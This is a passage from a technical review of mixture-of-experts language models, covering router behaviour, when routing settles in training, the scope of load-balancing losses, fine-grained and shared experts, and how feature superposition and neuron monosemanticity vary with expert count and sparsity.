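The router direction is clearly important to the experts, though there was only one layer where removing it did more harm than removing any of the other 32 directions. The comparison is also biased, because the router tends to select tokens with a large component along the router row. Removing that direction may therefore take away more of the input than removing another would.

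In a third experiment, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with running averages. Each expert keeps an average $\mu_i$ of the hidden states it has received, and the router picks the experts with the highest scores

$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i \cdot x}{\lVert \mu_i \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert} + b_i, \qquad \mu_i \leftarrow 0.99\,\mu_i + 0.01\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean of the expert's newest inputs and $b_i$ is a correction that rises when the expert receives too few tokens. The average forgets quickly, since an old batch loses half its weight after 69 updates. Nothing in this router learns from the model's errors.

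They trained a model of about a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens with this router, and an otherwise identical model with a learned router that used the same kind of correction. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), was 15.40 with running averages and 15.01 with the learned router, a 2.6% difference. The gap was largest for rare words and for tokens between several experts' territories, where an average is a poor guide.

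Ahrac and colleagues infer that tracking such averages is a substantial part of what learned routers do. Their result is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Experts adapt to whatever tokens they receive, so many consistent ways of dividing tokens might work nearly as well. Ahrac and colleagues compared the running averages only with learned routers. A comparison with a fixed assignment by token identity, like the one in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first layers, would have been useful.

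*ERMoE* starts from the opposite premise, that a mismatch between router scores and the experts' internal structure is a cause of unstable routing. It replaces the learned scores with a cosine similarity based on each expert's own set of directions. The mixed results in the table are consistent with both views, because a router can match its experts better than chance and still match them poorly.

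### When routing settles

Coupling can make early routing choices reinforce themselves, much as small early leads did in the first mixtures of experts. Routing would then settle early, and several groups have measured when it settles.

*OLMoE* (2024), which introduced the model of the same name, compares the eight experts the finished model picks for a token with those that earlier versions picked. Random choice would give an overlap of 12.5%. After 5,000 training steps, at most 1% of pretraining, the overlap was up to about 60%, or roughly five of the eight experts. At 40% of pretraining, it was up to about 80%. Later layers settled on their final choices sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest.

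Other models show the same early rise. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), a set of open models built for research, agreement with the final choices climbed steeply in the first few thousand steps and passed 70% in most layers by the middle of training. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) reports that routing also settled early in models with 158 million and 679 million parameters, and did so faster with a normalised sigmoid than with a softmax. The first-choice expert settled more slowly than the full set of eight in OLMoE, but showed more agreement than the full set in FLAME-MoE.

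The match between router and experts forms in the same period. In OLMoE, Ahrac and colleagues found the correlation between scores and expert responses already present after 5,000 steps. It stopped rising by about 20,000 steps, then declined but stayed positive. The derivation does not explain this decline, which would not be expected if the rows simply kept accumulating the same history.

According to *Ban&Pick* (2025), routing settles early, so it is largely fixed before the experts have matured, and the rest of training mostly deepens a division made on poor information. In Kawata and colleagues' proof, by contrast, the experts have to learn first. The OLMoE figures support *Ban&Pick*'s argument for most routing choices, but at least a fifth of the choices still change after 40% of pretraining, and the experts that lose or gain tokens as a result may matter a good deal.

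Agreement with the final model must reach 100% at the end, so it measures late changes poorly. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (Mouzouni, 2026) instead fitted a model of congestion to 20 OLMoE checkpoints. One number in that model measures how strongly routing favours using the experts evenly over choosing the best match for each token. This number rose from 14 to a peak of 36–39 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, then fell from 27 to 9 between step 400,000 and step 1.2 million. So the routing still changed considerably in the last two thirds of pretraining. It hardly changed in fine-tuning, and *OLMoE* also reports that the pattern of expert use stayed about the same then.

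Specialisation can also weaken after it has formed. In the small bilingual model studied in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the choice of expert quickly came to depend on the token's category, but this dependence declined after the eighth pass through the data, as tokens spread over more experts.

It is unclear how far these timings carry over to models with hundreds of experts per layer. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that in small models, a token's first-choice expert is less stable between checkpoints 200 steps apart when there are more experts. Zhou and colleagues also point out that stable routing doesn't imply that the neurons inside the experts have settled. An expert can keep receiving the same kinds of token while what it computes from them continues to change.

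### Overlapping inputs and different computations

In a top-8 model, each token helps train eight experts at once, so experts that often run together should come to respond to similar directions. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) examines six models to see whether such experts duplicate one another.

For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe how its inputs vary. They then measured the distance between two experts' sets of directions from the angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{128}$ between them:

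$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{128} \sum_{j} \sin^2 \theta_j}$$

The distance is 0 for identical sets of directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. By this measure, experts differ from one another about as much as each differs within itself. In OLMoE's fourth layer, the average distance between two experts was 0.84, while the average distance between the directions in which inputs vary within one neighbourhood of an expert's inputs and the expert's overall set was 0.88. Across the six models, the ratio of the first distance to the second ranged from 0.78 to 1.06.

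The router still makes meaningful choices among them. The selected experts' directions left 26% of a typical token unexplained in that layer, while another set of experts used equally often left 37%. The selected set did better in all 18 layers that Tian and colleagues examined.

They then tested whether the selected experts complement one another, with each covering what the others miss. In three of the models, they added the next selected expert to those ranked above it and measured what share of the unexplained remainder it accounted for. They did the same with the best-scoring expert the router had not selected, then repeated the comparison with other experts in the higher ranks. In the last layer of Mixtral, an open model that runs two of eight experts per token, the selected expert's advantage was 1.5 percentage points when added to its actual partner and 9.9 points when added to alternative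 partners. The selected expert had an advantage in all 39 comparisons, but the advantage was always smaller with its actual partners than with alternatives. The router seems to pick experts that suit the token for similar reasons, rather than experts that each handle a different part of it.

Even so, the extra experts were useful. Adding the next selected expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. The gains shrank quickly for lower-ranked experts. In OLMoE's last layer, the second expert reduced the error by 0.091 and the eighth by 0.003. Tian and colleagues also trained small models from scratch. Models that ran two of eight narrow experts had lower error than models that ran one of four wide experts, with nearly the same computation. This held in all three pairs of runs, although the number and width of the experts changed together.

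Experts can read the same directions and still be useful together because each applies its own non-linear function to them. One expert might use a direction to predict a closing bracket, while another uses it to predict a variable name. The distance measure also subtracts each expert's average input before looking for directions, and Ahrac and colleagues' running-average router relies on that average. Two experts can therefore overlap almost completely by this measure and still receive inputs with different averages.

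This matters to engineers who shrink models by merging or removing experts that look alike. Tian and colleagues recommend using similarity only to find candidates, then testing each removal with the remaining experts in place, because removing one expert changes what the others contribute.

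## How the requirement of equal use changes what experts learn

A router trained only to reduce prediction error tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Developers of MoE language models therefore generally add a rule that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. The rule ensures that every expert continues to be trained, but it can also disrupt the specialization that selection would otherwise produce. The amount of disruption depends largely on the group of tokens over which the rule measures equal use.

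### Why a few experts take over

As in the first mixtures of experts, an expert that starts with slightly higher scores can extend its lead. It runs more often, improves faster and becomes more useful to the model, so training raises its scores further. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Demons in the Detail* that the favoured experts soon dominate the layer and leave the other experts' parameters redundant.

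A linear router makes this worse when hidden states have a lot in common. Suppose every code token in a toy layer has the hidden state $(3, 1)$ and every prose token has $(3, -1)$. If an expert does well on code, training moves its router row a small step along $(3, 1)$. A step of 0.01 times that vector raises the expert's score on code by 0.10 and its score on prose by 0.08, even though the expert has not helped with prose. Without the shared first number, the states would be $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and success on code would lower the expert's score on prose.

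Collapse onto a few experts also wastes hardware. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and the whole layer has to wait for the chip with the busiest experts.

### A penalty or a bias

The usual remedy is the load-balancing loss. Let $f_i$ be the share of all selections that go to expert $i$. Let $p_{t,i}$ be the probability that a softmax over all $N$ experts gives to expert $i$ on token $t$, and let $P_i$ be its average over the $T$ tokens counted. The loss is

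$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Training adds it to the prediction error with a small weight. Since $f_i$ is a count and has no useful gradient, training treats it as a constant and changes the router only through $P_i$. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give the gradient for each score:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial z_{t,i}} = \frac{N}{T}\, p_{t,i} \Big( f_i - \sum_j f_j\, p_{t,j} \Big)$$

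The sum is the average load of the experts, weighted by how much this token favours each one. An expert's score on the token falls if its load is above this average and rises if its load is below it. This applies to every expert, including those that didn't run, so an unused expert can come back into use.

The alternative, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, adds no term of this kind to the loss. The layer adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score only for picking experts, like the correction in Kimi K3. After each training step, the bias changes by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

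$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\, \mathrm{sign}(\bar{C} - C_i)$$

where $C_i$ is the number of selections that expert $i$ received and $\bar{C}$ is the average over experts. Suppose an overloaded expert leads an underloaded one by 0.05 on some token, and $\gamma$ is 0.001. One bias falls and the other rises, so the lead disappears after 25 steps if the scores don't change in the meantime. Tao and colleagues note that a large $\gamma$ can make the loads swing back and forth, while a small one can lag behind a changing router.

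Because the bias is the same for every token, this method sends no gradient into the router's rows. Developers often call it loss-free balancing.

### The same routing under two balance scopes

Both methods count over some balance scope, the setting that mattered most in Falke and colleagues' experiments. For example, a model might have four experts, top-1 routing and a router that gives the chosen expert a probability of almost 1. One micro-batch contains code, which the router splits evenly between experts 1 and 2. Another of equal size contains prose, which it splits evenly between experts 3 and 4.

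Within the code micro-batch, $f$ and $P$ are both $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, and the loss is $4 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 2$. The prose micro-batch also has a loss of 2. Over both micro-batches together, each expert has a share of 0.25, and the loss is $4 \times 4 \times 0.0625 = 1$, the lowest value possible when $P$ equals $f$.

| Routing | Loss per micro-batch | Loss over both |
|---|---|---|
| Code to experts 1 and 2, prose to experts 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
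| Code and prose both spread evenly over all four | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to expert 1 | 4 | 4 |

The wide scope penalises only collapse, while the narrow scope also penalises sending code and prose to different experts. Under the narrow scope, a router scores best when it routes code and prose the same way.

Suppose the router is a little less confident, and a code token has probabilities $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. If loads are counted within the code micro-batch, the gradient-descent pushes on its four scores are $-0.07$, $-0.01$, $+0.04$ and $+0.04$, times $N/T$. These pushes move the token away from the code experts and towards the prose experts. If loads are counted over both micro-batches, they are all equal and all four pushes are zero.

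Narrow scopes became common because of how companies train large models. Each chip, or small group of chips, processes its own micro-batch, which may hold only a few sequences. Qiu and colleagues found that most open-source frameworks computed the loss within each micro-batch and averaged the results. They add that developers usually fill a micro-batch with text from a single domain, which is close to the worst case in the example.

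### Testing wider scopes

Qiu and colleagues proposed sharing the counts $f_i$ among all chips before computing the loss. This requires little communication, since each layer sends only one number per expert. If the chips can't hold a whole training batch at once, they process it in several rounds, and a buffer adds up the counts across rounds.

They tested this on models of three sizes, with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters, of which 0.6, 2.54 and 6.6 billion are active. The smallest has 64 routed experts per layer and the others have 160. Each model runs four routed and four shared experts per token. The table gives average perplexity on held-out text from several domains, with scope measured in sequences of 4,096 tokens.

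| Model | Training tokens | Method | Narrow scope | Perplexity | Wide scope | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B | 120 billion | Loss | 4 | 8.167 | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4B | 120 billion | Bias | 4 | 8.521 | 512 | 8.080 |
| 3.4B | 400 billion | Loss | 4 | 7.347 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15B | 400 billion | Loss | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43B | 120 billion | Loss | 8 | 5.862 | 128, with buffer | 5.779 |

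The wider scope did better in every comparison, by 1.4% to 3% with the loss and by 5% with the bias method. Benchmark scores mostly rose too. The 15-billion-parameter model went from 48.1 to 54.3 on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, but its score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, didn't change. In the smallest model, perplexity kept falling as the scope grew from 2 to 512 sequences, with smaller gains after 128. Widening the scope from 2 to 8 sequences helped more than increasing the experts run per token from four to six, which requires 50% more expert computation.

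A wide scope contains more varied text than a narrow one, and also more tokens, which makes the counts less noisy. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues computed the shares $f_i$ from a random sample of tokens from the whole training batch, no larger than a micro-batch.

| Training tokens | Micro-batch | Random sample of the same size | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion | 8.167 | 8.041 | 8.038 |
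| 400 billion | 7.383 | 7.214 | 7.198 |

The small random sample gave 98% of the improvement in the shorter run and 91% in the longer one, so nearly all of the benefit comes from variety. The strength of the narrow loss explains little of the benefit, since cutting its weight to a half or an eighth improved perplexity by about 0.01, compared with 0.13 for the wider scope.

Timing mattered as well. Qiu and colleagues trained the smallest model for 100,000 steps and changed the scope partway through.

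| Scope during training | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 sequences throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Using a narrow scope for only the first tenth of training removed almost half of the total benefit. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing that settles early, which fits the measurements on OLMoE. But in the last row, a late switch to the narrow scope removed nearly the whole gain, and it should have done little harm if routing were fixed by the halfway point. It seems that later training can easily damage the early routing, even though it has difficulty improving it.

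The choice of experts changed along with perplexity. With micro-batch balancing, the model used its experts almost equally on English literature. On code and mathematics, it selected a few experts slightly more often, but none had a selection frequency above 0.15. With batch-wide balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, few of which were also among the most used for code. General English text had fewer heavily used experts. The router also gave the selected experts more of its total probability.

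These results all concern routing specialisation. Qiu and colleagues did not remove experts or examine their features, and they acknowledge that their analysis rests mainly on selection frequencies. The experiments show that a wider scope improves prediction and makes routing follow domains more closely, but they do not show that the closer match to domains causes the better prediction. The looser constraint might improve prediction mainly in other ways, for instance by letting each token go to a better-suited expert regardless of the token's domain.

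The developers of DeepSeek-V3 reached a similar view at about the same time. They set the biases from expert loads over the whole batch at each training step, and kept a very weak per-sequence loss as a safeguard. Qiu and colleagues report that the developers also tried a balancing loss computed over the batch and found that it performed about as well as the bias method. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3's expert loads as an example of texts from different domains activating markedly different experts.

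The results on the smallest model support the same conclusion. At the wide scope, the loss and the bias method differ by only 0.04 in perplexity, much less than either improves when the scope changes. That comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two versions also used different functions to turn scores into weights.

Requiring equal use restricts what experts can learn even at the widest scope. If code makes up 10% of the tokens and a top-1 layer has four equally used experts, each expert must take 25% of the tokens. If one expert receives all the code, 60% of its tokens must still be something else. With 64 experts, each takes only 1.6% of the tokens, and code can fill six of them almost entirely.

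### Scope in current practice

A wide scope slows training, by 5.8% per step in the 43-billion-parameter model. Communication accounted for about one percentage point of this, and most of the rest came from chips that temporarily received too many tokens. Qiu and colleagues recovered more than half of the lost speed by adding a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main loss's weight, which raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

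Wide scopes are still not universal. Tao and colleagues describe Olmo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's training software, and list five possible scopes for the loss. The software implements the two narrowest, a single sequence and one chip's micro-batch. The other three exist only as designs. An exact batch-wide loss is awkward to implement because the software computes the gradients for each micro-batch before it processes the next one. A buffer like Qiu and colleagues' only approximates this loss, since later counts are not yet available for the first round of micro-batches.

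Olmo-core's bias method instead adds up counts over the full training batch and, by default, over all chips. Anyone who compares the loss with the bias method in this software therefore also changes the scope, and could easily mistake an effect of the scope for an effect of the method.

Tao and colleagues also show that a low balancing loss doesn't guarantee balanced use. Rewriting the loss around equal shares gives

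$$L_{\text{bal}} = 1 + N \sum_i \Big(f_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Big(P_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

If the busiest experts have below-average probabilities, the sum is negative and the loss drops below 1. For example, with two experts and six tokens, the router might choose expert 1 for two tokens with a probability of 1 and expert 2 for the other four with a probability of 0.6. Expert 2 receives twice as many tokens, but its average probability across all six is only 0.4, and the loss is 0.93, lower than the 1 that perfect balance would give. Tao and colleagues call this token gerrymandering, by analogy with electoral districts in which one party wins many seats narrowly and the other wins a few by a landslide. Computing the loss over more tokens doesn't remove the problem, because the same formula holds for any set of tokens.

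Tao and colleagues saw something similar in one of their training runs, a 48-layer model with 64 experts per layer and a per-sequence balancing loss. They continued the run from step 17,000 with two weights on that loss. With the larger weight, the balancing loss fell by 12%, but the worst ratio of the busiest expert's load to the average rose from 2.7 to 6.3, and prediction error rose from 2.47 to 2.52. With a tenth of that weight, the load stayed stable and prediction error fell to 2.36. They tested only one configuration and did not record the probabilities needed to confirm that gerrymandering was the cause, but the run does show that too strong a balancing loss can make the load less balanced.

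### What balancing does to the router's rows

Two groups have studied how the balancing loss changes the router itself. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$. Here $\mu$ is the part that all tokens share, and the individual parts $\xi_t$ average to zero. They replace the usual loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and $1/N$. For small scores, the softmax is nearly linear:

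$$p_{t,i} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\,(r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot x_t$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the router's rows. Averaging over tokens removes the individual parts, which leaves

$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_i \big( (r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot \mu \big)^2$$

This is zero only if $\mu$ gives every expert the same score. Balancing therefore cancels the shared direction's influence on the choice of expert, which is their Proposition 2. In the toy layer at the start of this section, $\mu$ is $(3, 0)$. Rows of $(1, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ would send both code and prose to expert 1, because its first entry gives it a lead of 3 on every token. Once the first entries are equal, code goes to expert 1 and prose to expert 2.

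The proof considers balancing alone. In real training, the prediction error also shapes the router, and Wang and colleagues expect the effect to be only partial. They looked for it in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing loss. Hidden states became more alike in the deeper layers, but the router's scores did not, and the router responded only weakly to the direction that the states shared. Trinity-Mini, which uses a bias method, didn't suppress the shared direction in this way. However, its hidden states didn't grow more alike with depth, so there was less of a shared direction to suppress. The two models also used different optimisers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

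In a more direct comparison, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters from the same initial weights, one with a balancing loss and one with biases, and measured the average cosine similarity between the rows of each router.

| MoE layer (of 9, counted from 0) | Balancing loss | Bias only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

On average, the rows were nearly three times as similar with the balancing loss as without it. Ahrac and colleagues attribute this to the loss's gradient, which updates every row with every token, not only the rows of the selected experts. If the tokens' average is not zero, all rows can pick up a common component along it. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the loss breaks the match between routers and experts and leaves the softmax with less information for telling experts apart.

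### Whether the two accounts agree

The two accounts are compatible. The router can ignore what tokens share even though the shared part spreads into every row, because a component that is equal in every row adds the same number to every score, and that number affects neither top-k selection nor the softmax. Three routers for the toy layer illustrate this.

| Rows of the router | Cosine similarity | Scores on code | Scores on prose |
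|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ | −1 | 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 |
| $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ | 0.8 | 10 and 8 | 8 and 10 |

All three choose the same experts and give them the same weights, 0.88 and 0.12 if both run. All three also satisfy Proposition 2, which requires the shared direction to have an equal effect on every expert, and not necessarily no effect. (In a router that uses a sigmoid, a common shift would still leave the choice of experts alone but could change their weights.)

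High similarity between rows is therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, and it is weak evidence of lost specialisation. Routing depends on the size of the differences between rows, and cosine similarity mixes these with the component the rows share. Subtracting the average row before comparing would give a fairer measure. The models' performance suggests that little was lost, since training perplexity was 15.09 with the load-balancing loss, only 0.5% higher than with biases. However, the loss was clearly worse at balancing load. The busiest expert received 53% more than the average load, compared with 8% more under the bias method.

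The balancing loss probably didn't produce the common component either. For any token, the loss's gradients with respect to the experts' scores sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent it can't move the average row. But AdamW rescales the updates, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

A likelier source is the router z-loss, which Ahrac and colleagues used only in the model with the balancing loss. It penalises the square of $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$ to keep scores small. With 64 equal scores, the penalty is zero when each score is −4.16. A linear router can shift all its scores down like this on every token only if its rows share a component that points opposite to the average hidden state. A third model with the balancing loss but no z-loss would show how much each loss contributes.

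Ahrac and colleagues propose that the common component in their router's rows lies along the average hidden state, but they did not measure its direction. If they are right, their router should respond strongly to the shared direction, whereas the router in gpt-oss-20b responds weakly, so the two findings may still disagree. This difference does not affect which experts the router chooses, as long as the component is equal in every row.

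### Why a narrow scope hides domains from the router

Proposition 2 may also explain why narrow scopes harm domain specialisation in particular. Wang and colleagues propose that the shared direction varies between small batches, which keeps the router from finding the informative directions. The toy layer shows how this could happen if we add a third number to each hidden state, $+1$ for punctuation and $-1$ for names, with both equally common in code and in prose.

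Over a mixed batch, the shared part is $(3, 0, 0)$. Balancing makes the experts' rows equal in their first entry, and the router can still use the other two to separate code from prose or punctuation from names. In a micro-batch of pure code, the shared part is $(3, 1, 0)$, and in one of pure prose it is $(3, -1, 0)$. A router balanced on both must have rows that are equal in their first two entries. The second entry, which distinguishes code from prose, can then no longer affect the choice of expert because it is part of what each micro-batch shares, so the router can only separate punctuation from names.

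Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation in training, but it fits an observation Qiu and colleagues make about earlier MoE models, most of which balanced expert use within micro-batches. The experts in those models showed some preference for particular tokens but hardly any for domains.

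## How the number, size and sparsity of experts change the features inside them

When a layer has few experts, each one must process a large share of the tokens, whatever the router learns. With eight equally used experts and two running per token, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens. Newer designs use more, smaller experts and run a smaller fraction of them on each token. These changes affect which features have to share an expert, and possibly how cleanly each expert's neurons represent them.

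### Cutting the same parameters into smaller experts

In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe two problems in models with 8 or 16 large experts. An expert that receives very mixed tokens must store unrelated knowledge in the same parameters, and several experts may duplicate knowledge that all tokens need. To address the first problem, they split every expert into $m$ smaller ones, each with $1/m$ of the neurons, and activate $m$ times as many per token, so the number of expert parameters and the computation per token stay the same.

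An expert's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. If an expert is split into four quarter-size experts that always run together with equal weights, they compute the same function as the original, apart from a scaling factor. But splitting also lets the router use one quarter without the other three. If a large expert has some neurons for French verbs and others for LaTeX brackets, splitting can put them in different experts.

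Dai and colleagues illustrate the added flexibility by counting combinations. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router picks 8 of 64 and has 4,426,165,368. The model still learns only 64 experts and adds up the outputs of the 8 selected. It can't learn a separate computation for each combination, since 100 billion training tokens would provide only about 23 per combination.

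The researchers trained several models on 100 billion tokens and measured prediction error on the Pile, a public text collection. GShard is an earlier design with large experts and top-2 routing.

| Model | Experts run per token | Active expert parameters | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 2 of 16 | 0.24 billion | 1.867 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 2 of 16 | 0.35 billion | 1.808 |
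| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared and 7 of 63, each quarter-size | 0.24 billion | 1.808 |
| All experts always on | 16 of 16 | 1.89 billion | 1.806 |

DeepSeekMoE nearly matched a model that used all its expert parameters on every token. To test whether DeepSeekMoE's experts were less interchangeable, Dai and colleagues blocked a fixed share of the highest-scoring experts for each token and let the router choose from the rest. Error rose faster in DeepSeekMoE than in the enlarged GShard, although both started at 1.808. DeepSeekMoE's remaining experts were evidently poorer substitutes. This is evidence that the experts are functionally specialised, but not of which features they encode.

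*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tests the effect of expert count more directly in image classifiers. For each expert, it compares the accuracy $y_c$ on class $c$ with the accuracy $\hat{y}_c$ after removing the expert:

$$d_c = \frac{y_c - \hat{y}_c}{y_c}$$

An expert devoted to one class would have $d_c = 1$ for that class and 0 for all others. On average, experts came closer to this pattern as their number increased. This is partly arithmetic, since dividing a fixed set of classes among more experts leaves fewer for each.

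### Experts that every token uses

To address the second problem, Dai and colleagues set aside one or more shared experts that process every token without routing. These are supposed to learn what is useful for all tokens, so that the routed experts don't have to learn it.

In Saxe and colleagues' networks, a pathway that is on for more examples learns faster, which gives a theoretical reason to expect a shared expert to learn what all tokens need. An average routed expert in DeepSeekMoE runs on one token in nine, so a shared expert, which runs on every token, would learn a universally useful mapping nine times as fast and leave little of it for the routed experts to learn. Without a shared expert, some functions must be duplicated if all experts are used equally. For example, if 8 of 128 experts run per token, each processes a sixteenth of the tokens, so at least 16 experts need a copy of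 any function that the layer must apply to every token.

The experimental evidence is less clear. When Dai and colleagues turned one of GShard's two active experts into a shared one, the model improved on most benchmarks even though the number of routing combinations fell from 120 to 15, so a count of combinations is a poor guide to quality. With 64 small experts, sharing 1, 2 or 4 of them made almost no difference (errors of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811). None of these comparisons included 64 small experts with no shared expert, so they don't show whether fine-grained models need one.

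Dai and colleagues also disabled the shared expert in the trained model and ran one more routed expert in its place. Error rose from 1.808 to 2.414, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2. They conclude that the shared expert holds fundamental knowledge that the routed experts lack. The trained model certainly depends on the shared expert, but the rest of the network had adapted to always having it. The test doesn't show that the routed experts have cleaner features than they would have had in a model trained without one.

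DeepSeek-V4 still has a shared expert, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba, runs 8 of 128 small experts and has no shared one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* concludes that fine-grained designs don't require shared experts, and suggests that balancing load over the whole batch lets common abilities form among Qwen3's routed experts. Qwen3's success shows that a strong model can work without shared experts, but it doesn't show whether leaving them out causes the routed experts to duplicate more features.

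### Superposition in a toy mixture

None of these studies measures how features overlap inside an expert. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, do so in small artificial networks where the features are known. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ independent features, most of them usually zero. Expert $e$ compresses the list into $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild it:

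$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x}^e = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\big)$$

A router picks $k$ of the $E$ experts and blends their reconstructions. Column $i$ of $W^e$ is the direction that expert $e$ uses for feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the expert fully represents the feature and 0 if it ignores it, so the sum of the squared lengths, $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$, roughly counts the features in the expert. Chaudhari and colleagues then compute the number of features per dimension:

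$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $p_e$ is how often the router uses expert $e$. A network that represents 50 features in 20 dimensions scores 2.5, and any score above 1 means that features share dimensions.

With 100 features, they compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with mixtures of 4 experts (5 dimensions each, one active), 10 experts (2 dimensions each, two active) and 20 experts (1 dimension each, five active). The number of features per dimension was highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose. They attribute this to routing, because when only one expert runs, a feature can interfere only with others in the same expert.

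The share of active experts stayed between 20% and 25% in this comparison, so the result concerns the number and width of experts, not how sparsely the router uses them. Width may explain much of the result. A one-dimensional expert has only two directions, positive and negative, so it can keep at most two features apart, whereas a wide expert has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. The experts in language models are far wider than one dimension, with hundreds or thousands of neurons.

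The formula is also ambiguous, because Chaudhari and colleagues define $p_e$ both as the probability of using an expert and as its average weight after top-k selection. The probabilities sum to $k$, but the weights sum to 1. For 20 one-dimensional experts with one feature each, of which five run, the correct answer is 1 feature per dimension. Using the probabilities gives 1, but using the weights gives 0.2. If they used the weights, the scores for the mixtures of 10 and 20 experts are too low by factors of 2 and 5. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the four-expert mixture, because $k$ was 1.

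Other experiments increased the total number of experts while keeping each expert's width fixed and running only one at a time. Superposition fell here too. However, these networks had only two or three features, and each added expert brought new dimensions, so the features also had more room.

The mixtures learned cleaner features but rebuilt their inputs less accurately than the dense network at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues show that a mixture could in principle match a dense network without any superposition by giving each possible set of active features its own expert. With 100 features and at most five active at a time, this would take about 75 million experts.

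The router's initial weights strongly affected which features an expert represented cleanly. In one test with four experts and 20 features of unequal importance, the first expert's router row initially pointed at the five most important features. That expert came to represent four of them cleanly, while the others, which started with less important features, represented none of theirs cleanly. When the features were assigned at random, each expert cleanly represented only the most important of those it started with. When all features were equally important, the experts put all of them in superposition.

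They also trained 100 mixtures of ten experts from ordinary random weights and another 100 with assigned features. Each expert had ten dimensions.

| Cleanly represented features | Experts, random start (of 1,000) | Experts, assigned features (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 335 |
| One | 387 | 382 |
| Two or more | 152 | 283 |

Even when features were assigned to them, experts averaged only about one clean feature each. When an expert had a clean feature, the router tended to choose that expert for inputs containing it. After a random start, experts with a single clean feature ran on about 10% of all inputs, but on 67% of inputs in which only that feature was active. Specialisation in routing and in representation thus went together in these networks, and small initial differences largely determined how.

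### Single neurons in full-size models

Herbst and colleagues looked for a similar effect in twelve language models, six with experts and six dense, but they used a different measure. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if its direction doesn't overlap with those of other features. Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which test whether single neurons line up with a concept. The two measures can disagree, because two perpendicular features can still be spread over the same two neurons if their directions lie diagonally between the neurons' axes.

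For each of the 58 concepts, such as "adverb", "LaTeX subscript" or "contains a digit", Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons in every layer and, in MoE models, in every expert. They used three quarters of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. For each concept and number of neurons, they kept the highest F1 score from anywhere in the model. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases the probe finds.

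When probes used a single neuron, the MoE models often scored close to their best, while dense models with similar numbers of active parameters scored much lower. The gap appeared for parts of speech, LaTeX, code and general text, and it narrowed as the probes used more neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total size and seven times as many active parameters, so neither the total nor the active parameter count explains the gap. Among the MoE models, those that run a smaller share of their experts scored higher. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing is the main reason for the cleaner neurons.

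The method itself could produce part of this pattern, because sparser models have more experts to choose from and fewer tokens to test each one on. The table shows this with figures calculated from the models' configurations, assuming that a concept's tokens spread evenly over the experts.

| Model | Share of experts run | Experts searched for the best probe | Test tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
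| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 |
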